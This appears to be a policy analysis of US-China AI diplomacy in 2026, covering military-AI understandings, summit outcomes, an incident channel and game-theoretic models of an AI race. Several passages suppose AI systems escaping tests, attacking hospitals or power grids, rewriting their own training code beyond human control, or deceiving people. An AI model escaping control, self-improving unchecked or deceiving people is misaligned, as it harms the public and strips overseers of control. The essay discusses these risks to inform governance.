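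The 2026 understanding is vaguer. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Under that last wording, Xi could order a blockade of Taiwan and let software choose which ships to sink. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

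Monitoring would be very difficult even with good definitions. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a drone that needs a human's permission to fire looks the same as one that doesn't. Inspectors would have to examine its software, which neither military is likely to show them, and its owner could change the software after they left.

Beijing gave up little in both understandings, because the Party already wants people, and specifically its own leaders, to decide when to go to war. The understandings are therefore weak evidence that China would accept a limit on military AI that put it at a disadvantage. An agreement to keep a human in control of every drone strike, including when communications fail, would be much stronger evidence.

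If a machine attacked by mistake, the two militaries would need to talk quickly. The PLA has often cut off contact to show displeasure. In November 2024, the month of the Lima understanding, it refused a meeting with the American defence secretary. Late that year, it ignored a request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, for a call. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but China's one-page statement gave few details.

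## Would Beijing slow down if the United States did?

Washington has not offered to slow down, so nobody knows whether Beijing would follow. Judging by what Chinese officials said and did in 2026, they would probably refuse a general slowdown that kept China behind. They might accept a narrower limit that applied only to AI neither government could control, if they could verify that American companies complied.

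Beijing's response would depend largely on why it wants advanced AI. If it mainly fears American power, an American slowdown would remove much of its reason to hurry, but if it mainly wants economic growth and firmer control at home, it would have little reason to follow.

### A game with invented numbers

A simple game shows how these motives interact. Suppose China and the United States each choose to hold back on frontier AI or to race. The table gives the value of each outcome to Beijing. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such values.

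| | Washington holds back | Washington races |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Beijing races** | 5 | 2 |

If Washington holds back, Beijing gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If Washington races, Beijing gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Beijing therefore does better by racing whatever Washington does. If the same numbers apply to Washington, both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

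These numbers cover only the rivalry. Advanced AI could also threaten the Party from within, for instance if officials came to depend on a system they couldn't control. This domestic threat lowers the value of racing by some amount *d*, whatever Washington does, so racing is now worth 5 − *d* or 2 − *d*.

Suppose Beijing believes that Washington will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to Beijing on average, and racing is worth *p*(5 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − *d*), or 3*p* + 2 − *d*. Holding back is therefore better for Beijing when *p* is greater than 2 − *d*.

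| Domestic cost *d* | What the AI does to Party rule | When Beijing should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Strengthens it | Never |
| 0 | Nothing | Never |
| 1.5 | Endangers it | If the chance that Washington holds back is above one half |
| Above 2 | Endangers it gravely | Always, even if Washington races |

So far AI has probably strengthened the Party, which makes *d* negative for much of the AI that Beijing already has. With a negative *d*, Beijing would keep building censorship and surveillance software even if every American laboratory closed. But *d* might be large for a system that rewrote its own code in ways nobody could follow. Chinese officials could therefore sincerely want limits on self-improving AI while pushing ahead with everything else.

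Holding back would protect China only from dangers posed by its own AI. An American system that escaped could still damage Chinese power grids. Fear of American accidents therefore gives Beijing a good reason to seek an agreement, but not to stop alone.

### What the game leaves out

The game does not include verification. With a domestic cost of 1.5, Beijing would race if it put the chance of American restraint at 30% and hold back if it put the chance at 60%. Good verification could raise its estimate by that much. Satellite pictures can show roughly how much electricity a data centre uses, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

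American companies are also ahead, and a freeze would keep them there. Suppose that this makes mutual restraint worth only 3 to Beijing. Holding back is then worth 3*p* and racing is still worth 3*p* + 2 − *d*, so *p* drops out of the comparison. Beijing should hold back only if *d* is above 2, whatever the United States promises.

A shared ceiling on capability would suit Beijing better than a freeze, because Chinese companies could keep working until they reached it. Washington should prefer a freeze for the same reason. People who call for a "slowdown" often don't say whether they mean a ceiling or a freeze.

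Private companies would also make a slowdown harder to enforce. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt work that a company doesn't offer to the public, so Beijing would need new rules, and probably inspectors, before it could promise that Zhipu or DeepSeek had stopped development. An American president would also have to make several rival companies comply.

Finally, Beijing may doubt that an American promise would last. An article in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*, as summarized by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, reports a tacit consensus in Beijing that hostility will return when Trump leaves office, if not sooner. The article is about relations in general and not AI, but officials who think this way would presumably expect an AI agreement to restrain the United States for only about two years.

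### Two published models of an AI race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ask how much safety competing teams will give up to win. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

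The teams also differ in "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader has an advantage of 0.3. At full enmity, the other team would take any risk to win, so the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep a level of 0.6. The other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it, while losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. It therefore has no reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its advantage divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

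This gives some support to Dario Amodei's view that a bigger American lead would leave more room for caution. But if Washington widens the lead with measures that China regards as hostile, enmity may rise too. If the lead and enmity both double, the leader is no safer than before. The extra room also helps only if the leader uses it. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year", and in the same conversation ruled out putting on the brakes.

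Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can work out how much safety it would have to give up to catch up. If this holds for countries, American and Chinese officials should be more willing to share methods of testing models than the test scores of their unreleased models.

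*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions usually used to justify a race to superintelligence also make racing self-defeating. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival that expected to lose everything might attack or sabotage the leader first, and that a rushed project might lose control of its own system. If a government did keep control, it would hold so much power that democracy at home might not survive. They conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of trust between the two countries, and that each would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

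The third danger looks different for China, which has no democracy to lose. A general secretary with an obedient superintelligence might welcome the extra power, while the rest of the Politburo would have reason to fear it. The argument also depends on governments expecting superintelligence to be decisive. Beijing has left 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong, which suggests that it doesn't expect decisive superintelligence soon. It may therefore feel less pressure to race than Katzke and Futerman assume, but also less pressure to make a deal.

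### How Beijing reacted to Mythos

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, and Beijing responded by pushing Chinese companies to match it. But this was a poor test of whether Beijing would respond to American restraint with its own, because no Chinese company could use Mythos and officials in Beijing saw it as a rival's weapon.

Both countries then took defensive measures, some of them aimed at each other. China's included the proposed ban on exporting hacking tools. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers, in a cybersecurity advisory, of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Chinese officials called this extraction a common industry practice.

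Mythos may also have helped start the official talks. About five weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep such models away from non-state actors, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Both governments can want this without trusting each other, because neither gains much when criminals hack hospitals.

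An agreement to keep dangerous AI from criminals wouldn't require either country to slow down. But China would give up more than the United States, because a serious agreement would have to keep the most dangerous models closed, and China gains more from open ones. Beijing's proposed export rules would give it the legal power to keep such models closed.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. Amodei wrote that pacing AI around the world "will require cooperation with China", but also that Washington should keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

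Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a reply to all three executives. Guo called for "open and inclusive" AI development but didn't say whether slowing down would be wise, or on what terms China would do it.

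A *Global Times* editorial accused Amodei of a "hidden agenda", according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU*. Its main charge was that he wanted to "strangle" China's development and widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown. It objected to the chip restrictions, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and tighter security against the theft of model weights.

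The objection to the order of events is fair, because a country that agrees to stop after its rival has pulled further ahead accepts a worse position than it has now. In the game above, that is enough to make American promises useless. The complaint about theft is much weaker. Any agreement to limit dangerous AI would need both countries to guard their models, because a stolen copy is outside everyone's control.

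The editorial writers also used the danger of AI to argue for access. They wrote that excluding China would "significantly increase" the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. They could be right that isolated developers repeat each other's mistakes. But the argument also serves China's interests, because it leads to more chips for China and no limit on what it does with them.

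Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes that Beijing's refusal to slow development came alongside Chen Yixin's essay on the risks of AI. The two positions are compatible if Beijing thinks the dangers come mostly from hostile foreigners and careless users, as Chen's list of risks implies.

Beijing's reaction is weak evidence of whether it would accept a fair slowdown, because the plan included chip controls. A Chinese government would have refused that plan whether it wanted a fair slowdown or only wanted to win. Trump also rejected the call, and gave China as his reason.

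### Three summits and a dialogue

Xi and Trump discussed AI at all three of their meetings between May and November 2026. The two governments described the results differently.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An agreement to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | The same, with a "protocol" on keeping models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI-related incidents | The same, under the name "super intelligence", but no American slowdown |
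| Shenzhen, November | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for human control of AI | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions |

The two countries' trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, lead the dialogue. They held the first session during economic talks on 20 to 23 September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They can speak directly to Xi and Trump, but having them lead also ties AI safety to tariffs and soybeans. If the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could easily collapse too. An earlier official dialogue, which met in Geneva in May 2024, led to little apart from the understanding on nuclear weapons that November.

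At the White House in September, Xi repeated his usual point that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters he would rather not share American AI with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up", as CBS News reported.

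Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence" for AI, but China's foreign ministry has kept saying "artificial intelligence". The ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These subjects are more specific than anything the Chinese side has published about the talks.

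The incident channel is the most concrete result. It could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to use it, because warning its rival about an escaped model would reveal what that model can do.

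The leaders went no further in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry noted Trump's call for cooperation but mentioned no agreed safety mechanism. Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting.

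The Taiwanese site UDN reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but no public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again within days at the G20 summit in Florida, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

So far the dialogue has essentially produced meetings and a promised telephone line. Neither country has agreed to delay a model or limit a training run. The American president has publicly refused to do so, so the lack of agreement is not particularly China's failure.

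### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to set it up in Shanghai. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who sees the organization as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains and that Japan, Britain, Australia and India have joined.

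At the Shanghai conference where he gave his speech on AI, Xi also said China would help developing countries by providing 5,000 places in AI training over five years and giving 30 countries access to a Chinese system for forecasting dangerous weather. He said AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and no country's "solo performance".

These are real benefits for countries that American companies often neglect. They would also make those countries more likely to adopt Chinese models and technical standards, and to support Beijing in United Nations debates about AI.

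The organisation can't do much to slow frontier AI, because the United States hasn't signed and China is the only known signatory near the frontier. If Beijing wanted to use the organisation for safety, it could start by accepting common rules for its own companies, such as an outside test for loss of control before any member's company releases a powerful model. Accepting such a rule would be convincing evidence that Beijing was serious, because it would bind almost nobody except China.

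### The hopeful reading

Some advocates of a slowdown think Beijing is more open to one than Washington assumes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements going back to 2017. MIRI, an American research institute, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, so it has a strong interest in finding China willing to cooperate.

Its best evidence comes from senior officials. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss "robust rules" through the United Nations. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

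The strongest warnings come from scientists. Andrew Yao, whose association represents China in discussions of AI safety, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi has said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. But he signed as an individual, so his signature doesn't commit the government to a pause.

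Scholars at Tsinghua University have more detailed proposals. Their research centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian argues that governments will increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts. If an American model escaped from a test and hacked a Chinese hospital, for example, Beijing might assume that the CIA had sent it. Xiao wants channels for reporting such incidents and joint discussions of safety testing, both of which have since entered the official agenda.

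Sun Chenghao is more cautious about military subjects. He thinks secrecy, mistrust and the difficulty of verification will block deep cooperation on them for now. He wants the two countries to start with less sensitive matters, such as a shared way to classify risks, and to ask other nuclear powers to promise human control over their weapons.

The two governments took up ideas like Xiao's within months, which is encouraging. But Xiao and Sun ask for communication and shared standards, and neither they nor the officials MIRI quotes propose that China slow down. The officials' statements show that Beijing wants to take part in making rules, and that officials can speak openly about losing control of AI. The November *Qiushi* article fits the same pattern.

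### The doubtful reading

Sceptics think Beijing talks about safety mainly to look responsible, especially beside an American president who calls warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", and to support its demand for influence over international rules. The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards.

This doesn't make the talk insincere. A government that feared AI would also want a say in the rules rather than let its rival write them all. The better evidence for the sceptics is that Beijing has imposed no binding rule on its own frontier laboratories to prevent loss of control, which it could do immediately and without Washington's agreement.

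A more suspicious view is that China wants a slowdown so that it can catch up. It clearly could if the United States stopped and China cheated. It could also catch up legally if both countries accepted the same ceiling, since Chinese companies would close the gap while American ones waited. China would gain much less from a freeze that both countries obeyed, because it could keep making chips, but so could Nvidia, on a far larger scale.

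If Beijing planned to use an American slowdown to catch up, it would probably welcome calls for one, or at least encourage them quietly. Instead, the foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. The insult to China may explain the tone, but the response fits poorly with a plan to trick the United States into stopping.

The same episode also weakens the hopeful reading. Beijing could have replied that it would slow down under inspection if the United States did, on equal terms and without new chip controls. Trump would almost certainly have refused, so the offer would have embarrassed Washington without obliging China to slow down. Officials may have feared that Trump would present the offer as proof that China wanted to hold America back, or that a later president might accept it. The simplest explanation is that Beijing doesn't want to promise to slow down, even hypothetically, while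 it is behind.

### Offers that would test Beijing

An offer tests Beijing's sincerity only if a bluffing government would respond differently from a sincere one. Proposals for more dialogue don't meet that condition because either government would accept them, and neither does Amodei's package, because either would refuse it.

Washington could instead offer to stop one dangerous kind of work and leave the chip rules unchanged. It might propose a six-month ban in both countries on letting a model rewrite the code that trains its successor, with inspectors from both countries visiting the largest data centres. Zhipu's self-improvement project would have to pause. If Beijing feared losing control of such systems, it would have good reason to accept, since this work carries the highest domestic cost in the game. If it was bluffing, it would probably praise the principle and then spend the six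 months arguing about the inspectors. Beijing could refuse inspectors in good faith, because any government would worry about espionage, but officials who wanted a deal would suggest another way to check compliance.

A deal on open models would be an easier test. Washington could give Chinese hospitals and banks early help in finding flaws in their software, which they could not get when Mythos appeared. In return, Beijing would keep the weights of Chinese models closed if their hacking skills passed an agreed level. China would lose some influence abroad but get help it badly wanted in April. This bargain seems the most likely of these to succeed, since Moonshot and Tencent have already weakened the hacking skills of models they released.

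How Beijing uses the incident channel will show whether it is willing to cooperate, even without a new agreement. If a Chinese company's model escapes and damages computers abroad, Chinese officials will have to choose between warning the Americans and hiding an embarrassing failure. An early, accurate warning would be stronger evidence of cooperation than another speech about human control.

### Offers that would test Washington

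Beijing can also test Washington by publicly offering a verified limit and asking for no chips in return. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down, and such an offer would largely remove that dilemma. If the American government still refused, it would be racing for reasons of its own, such as profit or military advantage over everyone, and could no longer put all the blame on China.

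China could also propose a common ceiling slightly above the best American model. American companies would gradually lose their lead, but the ceiling would protect them from a sudden Chinese breakthrough. Washington's answer would show whether it mainly wants safety from dangerous AI or a permanent advantage. It might reasonably say that it wants both, but the two governments would then at least be arguing about their real disagreement.

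Trump's own estimate that the United States leads China by a year suggests that Washington could slow down first at fairly low risk. With that lead, American companies could stop training more powerful models for three months and still be nine months ahead, even if China carried on at full speed. American officials would also learn how Beijing responds to restraint, which they have never had the chance to observe. But if Chinese models are only three months behind, as Raschka's comparison of public models suggests, the same pause could eliminate the lead.
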